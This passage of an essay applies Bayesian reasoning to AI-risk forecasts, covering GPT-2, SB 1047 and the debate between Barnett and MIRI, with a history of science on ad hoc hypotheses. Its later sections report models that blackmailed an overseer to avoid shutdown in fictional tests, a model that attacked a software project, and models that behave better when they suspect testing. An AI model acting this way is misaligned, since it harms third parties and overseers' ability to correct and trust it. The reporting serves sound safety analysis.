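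Even a claim of 2% risk per step eventually becomes less credible if nothing goes wrong, as the last column shows. But at 2% a step, the chance of at least one disaster in 35 steps is about 51%. Someone can therefore predict that each step will pass quietly while also thinking that a disaster is more likely than not in the long run.

### A danger at an unknown level

In the Ukraine calculation, the risk is the same at every step. Alexander thinks AI is more like the drug, where each higher dose is more likely to be the fatal one. A puzzle about searching a desk models that situation better.

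Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked people to imagine looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in one of a desk's eight drawers, each equally likely, and a 20% chance of being somewhere else. As each drawer turns out to be empty, the searcher can ask whether the letter is in the desk at all and whether it is in the next drawer.

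Suppose the drawers are now ten levels of AI capability, and there is a 20% chance that none of them is dangerous. The other 80% is spread evenly over the ten levels, so the danger has an 8% chance of first appearing at each one. The *hazard* is the chance that the danger appears at the next level, given that it has not appeared yet.

We can picture 100 possible worlds. In 20 of them, no level is dangerous. In the other 80, the danger appears at one of ten levels, with 8 worlds for each level. Passing the first five levels quietly rules out 5 × 8 = 40 worlds and leaves 60. The danger still lies ahead in 40 of those 60, so the total risk is 40/60, or about 67%. It lies at level six in 8 of them, so the hazard at that level is 8/60, or about 13%.

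For *n* levels and a starting risk *L*, the figures after *i* quiet levels are:

total risk = *L* × (*n* − *i*) / (*n* − *i* × *L*)

hazard at the next level = *L* / (*n* − *i* × *L*)

| Quiet levels so far | Total risk still ahead | Hazard at the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 8% |
| 1 | 78% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 74% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 67% | 13.3% |
| 7 | 55% | 18.2% |
| 9 | 29% | 28.6% |

Five quiet levels have reduced the total risk by a sixth, but the next level is two-thirds more dangerous than the first one was. Sceptics tend to leave out the second figure and worried people the first, because it weakens their case. Which figure matters more depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to build a level-six system needs the hazard of that level, while someone choosing whether to spend a career on AI safety needs something closer to the total.

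The rising hazard is consistent with the conservation of expected evidence, even though anyone could have predicted the rise from the start, because "the next level" refers to a different level each time. The chance that level six is the dangerous one was 8% at the beginning. There was a 60% chance that the first five levels would be quiet, which would raise that figure to 13.3%, and a 40% chance that the danger would appear earlier, which would reduce it to zero. The average is 0.6 × 13.3%, or 8%.

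Falk and colleagues illustrate this with a scene from a Graham Greene novel. A host offers six guests a barrel of six Christmas crackers. He says that five hold large cheques and the sixth holds a bomb, but the bomb may be a hoax. One guest rushes to go first because the odds will never be so good again. If the chance of a real bomb is one half, though, each place in the queue has the same 1 in 12 chance of being the fatal one. Later guests face a higher hazard only if no earlier cracker has exploded.

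So a higher hazard at level six is not by itself a reason to raise the total. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, noticed that many people became much more worried when systems such as GPT-4 appeared. He thinks this can make sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon, or if they saw other unexpected evidence, such as experts resigning over the danger. Someone who had fully expected GPT-4 should already have included it in their estimate.

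People find it hard to see that the overall chance falls while the chance at the next step rises. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students two problems each, one about the desk and one about waiting for a late bus that might not be running. Only 12 students realised that the two chances move in opposite directions, and none gave a fully correct set of numbers. In about two-thirds of the answers, the student kept one of the chances fixed, for example by insisting that the chance of the letter being in the desk was still 80%.

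A clearer version of the desk problem, with ten drawers of which two were locked, helped a third of a second group get the right answer. None of them could then solve the bus problem, which has the same structure. Experienced forecasters might do better than these students did on puzzles, but both of the students' errors are easy to make about AI. A worried person who still puts the total risk at 80% after nine quiet levels is wrongly keeping the total fixed, while a sceptic who thinks level ten can be no riskier than level one is making the same mistake with the risk per level.

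### When no level is dangerous, or the hazard does not rise

Some readers of Alexander's essay objected that he had assumed the point in dispute, that AI will eventually become dangerous. To show how much depends on that assumption, the next table keeps the ten levels and changes only the starting chance that none of them is dangerous.

| Starting chance that no level is dangerous | Total risk: at the start / after five quiet levels | Hazard: at the start / after five quiet levels |
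|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% / 100% | 10% / 20% |
| 20% | 80% / 67% | 8% / 13.3% |
| 50% | 50% / 33% | 5% / 6.7% |
| 90% | 10% / 5.3% | 1% / 1.05% |

The same five quiet levels can reasonably alarm one person and reassure another, depending on what each believed at the start. If someone is certain that a dangerous level exists, quiet levels before the last don't reduce the total, and the hazard doubles by the halfway point. Five quiet levels cut the total almost in half and barely change the hazard for someone who starts out 90% confident that no level is dangerous.

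Alexander defends the assumption by saying it would be surprising if AI in 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. That is convincing, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that AI has already reached part of that threshold. But AI could pass all ten levels without a catastrophe if alignment or oversight succeeds, so someone can be sure that AI will become capable of terrible things and still assign a large share of the probability to "never".

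Other readers asked how many safe doses it would take before the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless. With ten levels, the total in the table falls to 29% after nine quiet ones and to zero after ten. But nobody knows how many levels there are. If there are twenty, five quiet ones reduce the total only from 80% to 75%, and the hazard rises only from 4% to 5%. Alexander's essay also uses the example of Fidel Castro, who was certain to die, but at an unknown date. Life tables show roughly when a man of Castro's age will die, and if he had reached 150, people would have had good reason to wonder whether he was mortal. There is no life table for AI, so a forecaster has to choose the range of levels beforehand. Otherwise, the forecaster could add a new level at the top whenever one passes quietly and keep the total near 80% for ever.

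The model also assumes that each step leads closer to the danger. Alexander accepts that this is false of Penny's elections, where the risk of dictatorship is the same each time. If you know that the risk is 2% per step, it is still 2% after a quiet step. But if you are unsure whether it is 2% or zero, quiet steps lower your estimate for both the next step and the long run. If you start with even odds between the two, your estimate for the next step is 1%, and it falls to 0.97% after three quiet steps.

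AI risk probably includes both a hazard that recurs at a steady rate and one that rises with capability. Each month that millions of people use the same model is another chance for someone to misuse it, and the monthly risk is roughly constant until the model or its safeguards change. Releasing a more capable model is more like raising the dose of a drug. A quiet year with existing models should therefore make people less worried about those models, but it is much weaker evidence about the next generation. Forecasters can apply the same reasoning to years instead of capability levels when they revise a predicted date that has passed.

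The hazard could even fall as AI improves. One of Alexander's critics suggested that defenders who have good AI systems, and have practised stopping attacks by similar ones, could probably stop an attacker with a somewhat stronger system. Another replied that a tenfold difference in computing power might be too much to overcome, and that the defenders' systems might be unreliable or fighting one another. Choosing between these views would require evidence about whether defences are improving faster than attacks, which the arithmetic doesn't provide.

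### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 is a good test case because the warning and the later findings are both on record. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, February 2019) described a system with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. The company withheld the full model and released a much smaller version. It said it could "imagine" people using such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing.

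OpenAI gave no probability or date for any of these harms. It described its decision as an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, so it hoped only to limit who did so at first and to give people time to discuss the implications. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some AI researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

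OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with larger versions in May and August and the full one in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explained that the gaps between releases left time to study the risks and benefits of each size. Some of what OpenAI learned was worrying. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In a Cornell University study, 72% of a group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

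In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not know of every threat, and that misuse would become more likely as the text became more reliable. A partner institute had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI released the full model partly because it was only slightly more convincing than the version already available, scoring 6.91 out of 10 for credibility against 6.72. This corresponds to a very small increase in the dose in Alexander's example.

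Suppose that in February someone gave a 50% chance to the claim that people will misuse text generators like GPT-2 on a large scale. OpenAI gave no probabilities, so this figure and the ones below are invented. Nine months is a short time, and much spam and propaganda goes undetected, so say that a report of no strong evidence had an 85% chance if the claim was true and a 98% chance if it was false. The likelihood ratio is 0.85 / 0.98, or about 0.87, and the estimate falls from 50% to about 46%. If OpenAI had said in February that strong evidence had a 90% chance of appearing by November if the claim was true, the 85% would have been 10%, and the estimate would have fallen to about 9%.

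Even the fall to 46% may be too large. OpenAI published its finding together with the full model, so the quiet months were evidence only about the smaller versions then in public use. The decision to hold the full model back may also have helped keep things quiet. Misuse did occur with later models, and OpenAI admitted that it had been slow to deal with some instances for which it had no clear policy.

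It is reasonable to cite GPT-2 against people who were sure that it would flood the internet with fake news, but it is almost no evidence about whether much more powerful systems are safe. None of the harms that OpenAI listed was a catastrophe, and few people would have expected one from a system that sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Suppose a worried person put the long-run risk at 20% and thought that, if the risk claim was true, GPT-2 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Seeing no catastrophe would lower their estimate only to 19.998%.

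### The compute thresholds in SB 1047

Alexander's main AI example is a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to safety-test their largest models. He describes critics who say safety advocates were afraid of models trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations, then 10²⁴, and are now afraid of 10²⁵, although each size turned out to be safe. He answers that this is the patient's argument against the doctor.

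He gives the bill's threshold as 10²⁵ operations, which is wrong. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covers models made by further training a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

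The tenfold difference affects what the threshold could have predicted. GPT-4 reached 10²⁵ operations in March 2023, according to *Data on AI Models*, a database kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. A threshold at that level would have applied to models that people had already used for more than a year before the vote. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the first model to pass 10²⁶ was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It came out in February 2025, six months after the vote.

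The bill required developers of models above 10²⁶ to be able to shut them down, to write a safety plan, and to test whether they posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and harms of similar severity. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, written by the bill's supporters, presented the limits as a way to confine the duties to the few developers who make the most expensive models. The bill did not forecast that a model above 10²⁶ would cause harm, so no prediction in it failed when Grok-3 passed that threshold without a disaster.

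Support for a rule is still some evidence of how likely a person thinks the harm is. Suppose the duties would cost a developer $10 million per model (an invented figure) and would reliably prevent a $500 million disaster. They would be worth the money if the chance of that disaster was above 2% per model. Someone who backs the rule on those grounds must therefore think the chance is at least 2%, and quiet outcomes can count against that estimate.

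Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. If all of them proved harmless, the earlier table suggests that confidence in a 2% claim would fall from 50% to 35%. That considerable drop assumes that each model is a separate test. If the danger begins at a certain level of ability, and all 30 models are about equally able, the first few provide most of the evidence, much as giving a thirtieth patient 100 mg of a drug adds little evidence about the effects of 1,000 mg. If the danger is that someone will misuse whichever model is available, each new one is closer to a separate test.

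The critics in Alexander's example have a better case against the lower thresholds. Some safety organisations proposed controls on models trained with 10²³ operations or more, roughly the scale of GPT-3. Only two models had passed that mark in 2020, but by Epoch AI's count developers released more than 40 in 2023 alone. Anyone who thought that each of those had a 10% chance of causing a disaster should have abandoned that estimate by now. Someone who put the chance at one in 1,000 has much less reason to revise it, but would need another argument to justify a costly rule.

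Training compute is also a poor measure of how close AI has come to a dangerous level. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which disappointed many people in early 2025, added to doubts that bigger training runs still brought large gains. Developers can also make a model more capable through further training after the main run. Epoch AI counts the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its predecessor V3, on which R1 was built, as a single model because they share one main training run. A system could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a new compute threshold, or cross one with little added danger. Defining milestones by what AI can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help, would make quiet outcomes more informative.

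## Deciding which premise a failed prediction counts against

When a prediction fails, probability theory can divide the blame between the central claim and the auxiliary hypothesis behind it.

Suppose testers examine a new AI model for a hidden tendency to seek power. Someone gives a 30% chance to the central claim H, that the model has the tendency, and a 90% chance to the auxiliary hypothesis A, that the tests would reveal such a tendency if it existed. If H and A are both true, the testers will find something, but they find nothing.

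Of 100 equally likely worlds, the model has the tendency in 30, and the tests would have revealed it in 27 of those. The clean result rules out those 27 worlds and leaves 73. The model has the tendency in 3 of the 73, so the probability of H falls from 30% to about 4%. If the person had given the tests only a 50% chance of working, the clean result would have ruled out 15 worlds and left 85, and the probability of H would have fallen only to 15/85, or about 18%.

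The general formula is:

P(H after the failure) = P(H) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H) × P(A))

The rule applies when H and A are independent, when together they rule out what happened, and when what happened is equally likely under every other combination of true and false. The failure multiplies the odds of H by 1 − P(A) and the odds of A by 1 − P(H), so the odds fall by a larger factor for the assumption people were less sure of. In the first version of the example, the probability of A falls only from 90% to 86%.

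This is why people need to state their confidence in A before the result arrives. After a clean result, a worried person can say the tests were never much good, put A at 50%, and keep H at 18% instead of 4%. A sceptic can decide the same tests were 99% reliable and push H below 0.5%. Without a record of their earlier views of the tests, nobody can show that either of them changed A to get the answer they wanted.

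### When the less certain assumption escapes

The philosopher Michael Strevens derived the formula in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001). His version also covers cases where H and A are not independent, if P(A) is replaced with the probability of A given H. He assumed that the evidence affects H only by showing that H and A are not both true. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this assumption is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the problem.

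The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained why the moon seemed to be slowly speeding up, and astronomers celebrated a triumph for the theory. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the theory no longer fitted the observations. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that neither tidal friction nor anything else was changing the earth's rotation enough to matter. Jon Dorling first analysed the case in 1979 and returned to it in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982).

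Scientists often protect a central theory in this way, as the philosopher Imre Lakatos stressed, and some commentators saw this as dogmatism. Dorling argues that the astronomers reacted just as Bayes' rule required, because almost every serious rival to Newton's theory had the same trouble with the moon. They could explain the observation by giving up the auxiliary hypothesis, but not by giving up Newton's theory.

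Dorling's calculation therefore needs a third number, *r*, the share of H's rivals that would explain the observation even if A were true, with each rival weighted by its probability. The rule becomes:

new odds of H = old odds of H / (1 + *r* × old odds of A)

new odds of A = old odds of A × *r* × (1 − P(H))

If *r* is 1, these reduce to the simple formula. For the moon, Dorling guessed that *r* was about 2%. The table compares the two calculations, first with his main estimates of what a nineteenth-century astronomer believed, and then with the two starting probabilities swapped.

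| Starting probability of Newton's theory / of the auxiliary | After the failure, if all rivals explain it | After the failure, if 2% of rivals explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 60% | 78% / 13% | 89.7% / 0.3% |
| 60% / 90% | 13% / 78% | 56% / 6.7% |

The last row contradicts the rule that a failed prediction counts more against the less certain assumption. This astronomer was much surer of the auxiliary assumption than of Newton's theory, but still loses almost all confidence in the auxiliary.

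A theory gets no such protection if rival theories made the result likely. Dorling's example is Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose, as most rival theories would have suggested, so *r* was close to 1 and Marx's theory became much less credible. Whether resistance to contrary evidence is a flaw in human reasoning depends in each case on numbers like *r*, though Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists often treat it as one.

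### Did language models refute an old claim about human values?

Language models such as GPT-4 mostly do what people mean. For years before these models existed, people worried about AI told stories about machines that do exactly what people say, with terrible results. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that some of the people who told these stories should now think alignment is easier than they had thought. He addressed the argument to Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

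The argument depends on distinguishing three things an AI might do. It might *understand* what people value, as a swindler understands a victim. It might provide a usable *specification* of those values, so that people can ask it how good or bad an outcome would be and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. Or it might *care* about those values and act on them. An AI that understands people's values may still not provide a specification, because it can lie or stay silent.

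Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected advanced AI to understand people, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about anyone. But he says MIRI expected both of the other steps to be hard, and that GPT-4 has made the specification step look much easier. It answers moral questions sensibly and openly, and it usually does what the user meant. Developers might soon be able to ask a similar model to score outcomes and build those scores into another system as its goal.

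Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's model of the world, and that MIRI had always been writing about preferences. Soares similarly recalled people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, but "the hard bit is in making it care". On this account, GPT-4's understanding of human values is no surprise, and MIRI never made the prediction that Barnett says has failed.

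### What the older texts said

Several of the texts that Barnett collected do treat specification as a serious obstacle. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone asks a genie to get their mother away from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. The wish left out most of what the person wanted, and a full statement would have had to be long enough to cover "all the judgments you would make". In a 2016 paper on how machines might learn values, Soares wrote that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task."

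In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. "As fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic," he said. The first problem he named was that the goal Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cared about. Later he said the critical work was mostly in designing a good way for AI to learn values and in making sure the AI then pursued what it had learned.

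MIRI's writing from the same period supports its reply. In its 2017 technical agenda, MIRI warned that a system clever enough to work out what its operators intend may still not do it, and "must also somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue" those intentions. It compared such a system to people who learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but still use contraceptives. In the next paragraph, however, it called writing out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form "implausible if not impossible", and proposed that AI should learn them from data instead.

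Both sides also say that Bensinger's essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* supports them. Its title sounds like MIRI's present position. The essay argues that programmers will give an early AI a flawed goal, and that the AI will still pursue it "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values". Barnett points out that this AI cares a great deal about the goal it was given, and that the fault lies in how people specified it.

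The texts support Barnett on the history, since MIRI's writers did think it was hard to specify human values as well as to make an AI care about them. But they warned about making an AI care long before GPT-4, so they did not invent that worry to escape a failed prediction. Mechanize, a company Barnett later co-founded, complains more broadly that the theory is not subject to any real test.

Bensinger's essay also depends on an auxiliary hypothesis about the order in which abilities would arrive, and that hypothesis did fail. If AI understands people only after it has become too powerful to correct, its understanding comes too late to help anyone write its goals. In 2010 a commenter wrote that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky praised the line. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect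 AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and that this surprise changed some of their models of AI. One commenter on Barnett's post thinks that most people in the field made a similar change between 2007 and 2023, and that some have forgotten it.

### Putting numbers on the disagreement

People could agree that specification had turned out to be easier and still disagree about how much safer that makes the future. Suppose someone thinks AI will end up with harmful goals if either step fails, and gives specification a 60% chance of failing and caring an independent 50% chance. The total risk is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. If GPT-4 leads them to lower the first figure to 10%, the total falls to 55%. For someone who started with a 95% chance that the caring step would fail, the same revision lowers the total only from 98% to 95.5%. MIRI's writers say they were always closer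 to the second position.

GPT-4's behavior may also be evidence about caring, and the formula for dividing blame applies to it. Let H be the claim that the caring step will fail, so that training leaves powerful AI with goals that conflict with what people want. Let A be the assumption that such a failure would already show in a model like GPT-4 as frequent harmful responses to ordinary requests. H and A together are hard to reconcile with users' everyday experience, in which such responses are rare.

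If the person above had put A at 70%, H would fall from 50% to 23%. With A at 10%, H would fall only to 47%. With specification failure at 10% in both cases, the total risk of harmful goals would be 31% in the first and 53% in the second. These figures are invented, but they show that most of the remaining disagreement is about A. Nobody at MIRI published a probability for A before GPT-4, so readers have to infer one from stories about genies and brooms. The story of a magic broom that floods a room at the first attempt suggests that the trouble would appear early, but Soares presented it in a talk about smarter-than-human AI, which GPT-4 was not.

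People worried about AI risk can't protect H here the way Dorling protected Newton's theory. People who expected AI to pick up human values from human text had predicted roughly what happened, so *r* is high, and H should bear its full share of the failure.

People also disagree about whether the specification is good enough. An AI that searches very hard for the highest-scoring outcome may find a strange one that the scoring system rates well by mistake. Writers on alignment call this *edge instantiation*, and it gets worse as the search becomes more powerful. A model that judges everyday situations as well as an average person could still misjudge these strange outcomes. Barnett answers that demanding more than human-level judgement is unreasonable, and that the standard in the essay about the burning building was only the judgement a person would make. That is a fair reading of the essay,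 but GPT-4's answers to ordinary users do not show how well its judgement would hold up against a much stronger system searching for its errors.

### What each view implied for 2025 and 2026

In 2023, Barnett did not expect AI in the near future to fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron, and he offered to bet that models would soon judge outcomes about as reliably as people do. A year later he restated his target as the belief, common around 2015, that an AI would rigidly pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme. MIRI's reply included no dated forecast, but people can compare its implications with later events.

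| View | Ordinary requests | Situations where a goal conflicts with good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Older stories about literal goals | AI follows the words and defeats their purpose | AI pursues the goal, and does more harm as it becomes more capable |
| Barnett | AI does what the user meant | AI can say which outcome is better; whether it acts on that is a separate question |
| MIRI's reply | AI may do what the user meant, which reveals little about its goals | AI knows what people want and sometimes does something else |

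Models have handled ordinary requests as Barnett expected, and even some researchers who are still very worried about future models agree. One is Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who calls most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025).

Models did much worse in situations of conflict. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. In one version, an AI instructed to serve American interests learns that a man called Kyle is about to shut it down, and finds emails about his affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning of a model that chose to threaten him. The model recognised that this "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead because its main instruction was to serve American interests.

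This looks like MIRI's case of an AI that knows and does something else. It also looks a lot like the broom, since the model kept following one instruction after anyone who gave it would have wanted it to stop. The old story about literal goals is therefore more relevant than everyday use of chatbots suggests. A real incident followed in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked an actual software project during a British government security test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real and unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

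### Whether good training carries over

If models can know what is right and do otherwise, it matters a lot whether developers can train them to act on what they know, including in situations the training did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, whose initial training finished before Anthropic published the blackmail tests, so it could not have read about them. They measured how often it misbehaved across fictional scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows the rates after different kinds of extra training, along with the amount of training data in tokens (the word fragments that models process).

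| Extra training | Data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging. In those conversations the person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. How well the answers were written mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misbehaviour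 rose to 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. Such gains also survived later training by trial and error.

The second row of the table is more worrying, because training on thousands of correct examples did little when the examples showed only the right action. Training on imitations of a test could also hide a problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. A developer who looked only at the blackmail scores would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

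Other work from 2026 also found that good training can carry over, but not reliably. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. Developers can use this effect to steer a model, but it also means that models can learn different things from the same examples of good conduct. OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved behaviour on several other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

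Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic seven months after the results on Claude Sonnet 4, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that carefully chosen training can carry over to a particular set of tests but warned that those tests could miss other dangerous situations. Together, the findings count against both the view that training can never reach beyond its own examples and the view that good values will spread through a model without much effort.

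Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading that reasoning is one of the main ways people can see why a model behaved well. As models write out less of their reasoning, a model with bad goals is more likely to go unnoticed. That lowers the probability of A, so good behaviour will be weaker evidence about a model's goals unless people find other ways to look inside it.

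### Testing the auxiliary hypothesis separately

People who expect alignment to be fairly easy also have failed predictions to explain. Suppose an optimist in early 2025 was 70% confident that ordinary safety training gives models good values (H), and 50% confident that the training already covered work in which an AI acts on its own (A). Together, H and A implied that Claude would not blackmail anyone. When it did, the optimist's confidence should have fallen, by the formula, to 54% in H and 23% in A.

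Anthropic then investigated the auxiliary hypothesis. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail: the safety training had accidentally rewarded it, other training had encouraged it, or the safety training had left gaps. They concluded that gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model could not use tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

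If independent checks show that A is false, the optimist's H goes back up to 70%, because the blackmail no longer counts against it. This is a much better defence than deciding after the event that A had always been doubtful. But the optimist needs a new defence for July 2026, because Anthropic had rebuilt its safety training before Claude Mythos 5 attacked the software project. The new training may not have covered that kind of security work. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, which could mean that Anthropic has closed another gap in the training. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when they believe the situation is real.

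## Telling a principled revision from an ad hoc one: the population bomb

Suppose the optimist blames Claude's blackmail on a gap in its safety training, and then blames the attack of July 2026 on another gap. Both explanations could be correct. But if the optimist blames every bad result on another gap, no result can count against the claim that ordinary training gives models good values. A worried person can make their own view just as untestable by saying, after each harmless model, that the dangerous one is still to come. We have to judge such explanations together as well as individually.

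### Revisions that predict and revisions that absorb

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought we should judge the whole series of theories, which he called a *research programme*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes a programme as having a "hard core" of claims that supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they change when a prediction fails. Supporters also have a rough plan for making those changes. For example, when a planet strays from its predicted path, a follower of Newton looks for another body pulling on it.

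Lakatos saw nothing wrong with protecting the core for a while, since no theory explains every result. He called a programme *progressive* if each change yields predictions that neither the previous version nor any rival made, and if some of them come true. It is *degenerating* if the changes yield no new predictions, or if the new predictions keep failing. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared after his death about when he had said it would. Nobody could have predicted the date and place so precisely without Newton's theory.

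Marxism was Lakatos's main example of a degenerating programme. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution to come in the most industrial country, and socialist states to live in peace with one another. The revolution came in Russia, which had little industry, and the Soviet Union and China later fell out. Marxists explained each event, but always afterwards. Lakatos had been a committed Stalinist before the Hungarian regime imprisoned him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he wanted a standard that Soviet Marxism would fail. So the fact that Marxism fails his standard is weak evidence that the standard is a good one.

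He set no deadline for giving up on a degenerating programme, because some recover. This makes his account hard to use for anyone who has to decide what to believe now. Bayes' rule helps because each failed prediction lowers the probability of the programme's core by some amount, even if nobody is ready to abandon it.

### Neptune and Vulcan

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier rescued Newton's theory once, then failed when he tried the same method again. To explain the path of Uranus, he assumed that Newton was right and worked out where an eighth planet would have to be. John Couch Adams did a similar calculation in England. In September 1846 Le Verrier sent his result to Johann Galle in Berlin, who found Neptune the night the letter arrived, within one degree of the predicted position.

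Le Verrier had worked on Mercury before he took up Uranus, and in 1859 he published a more thorough study of Mercury's motion. The point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the sun was shifting by 43 arcseconds (43/3,600 of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory predicted. He proposed that an unknown planet or a belt of asteroids lay inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor then reported seeing a black dot cross the sun, and in January 1860 Le Verrier announced the planet Vulcan, which he said orbited the sun in just under 20 days.

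Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, points out that the two rescues had the same form. Each new assumption was worked out from the details of a particular failure and predicted where astronomers should find a planet. Astronomers searched for both planets and found only one, so a reasonable rescue can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* draws the lesson that nobody can know beforehand which assumption to blame.

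Le Verrier's later conduct was harder to defend. He announced dates on which Vulcan would cross the sun, and when it failed to appear he adjusted the orbit and announced more. Astronomers kept searching during eclipses until 1908, when two at the Lick Observatory in California declared the question closed. In 1915 Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for the 43 arcseconds without a new planet. It was reasonable to take Vulcan seriously in 1860, given what had happened with Neptune, but anyone who still believed in it after twenty years of missed crossings needed a much better defence.

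### What makes a rescue ad hoc

Popper considered a rescue ad hoc if nobody could test it independently of the failure it explained. One of his examples came from the late nineteenth century, when physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether. An experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects shrink slightly in the direction they are moving, by just enough to hide the effect. Lorentz admitted that inventing a special hypothesis for each new result was "somewhat artificial".

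The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed in 1959 that this example did not fit Popper's rule, because the shrinking hypothesis made a separate prediction, which a later experiment had proved wrong. According to Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, Grünbaum concluded in 1976 that an ad hoc hypothesis may well have consequences of its own, but that when people call it ad hoc, either nobody has yet found evidence for those consequences or the evidence has gone against them. On this view, a hypothesis that is ad hoc this year could stop being so if a test supports it next year.

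Lakatos used "ad hoc" in three senses. A change could be ad hoc because it made no new predictions, because nobody had confirmed the ones it made, or because it did not follow from the programme's own plan for dealing with problems. The proposal of Vulcan was ad hoc only because nobody had confirmed its predictions, since looking for another planet was part of the Newtonian plan.

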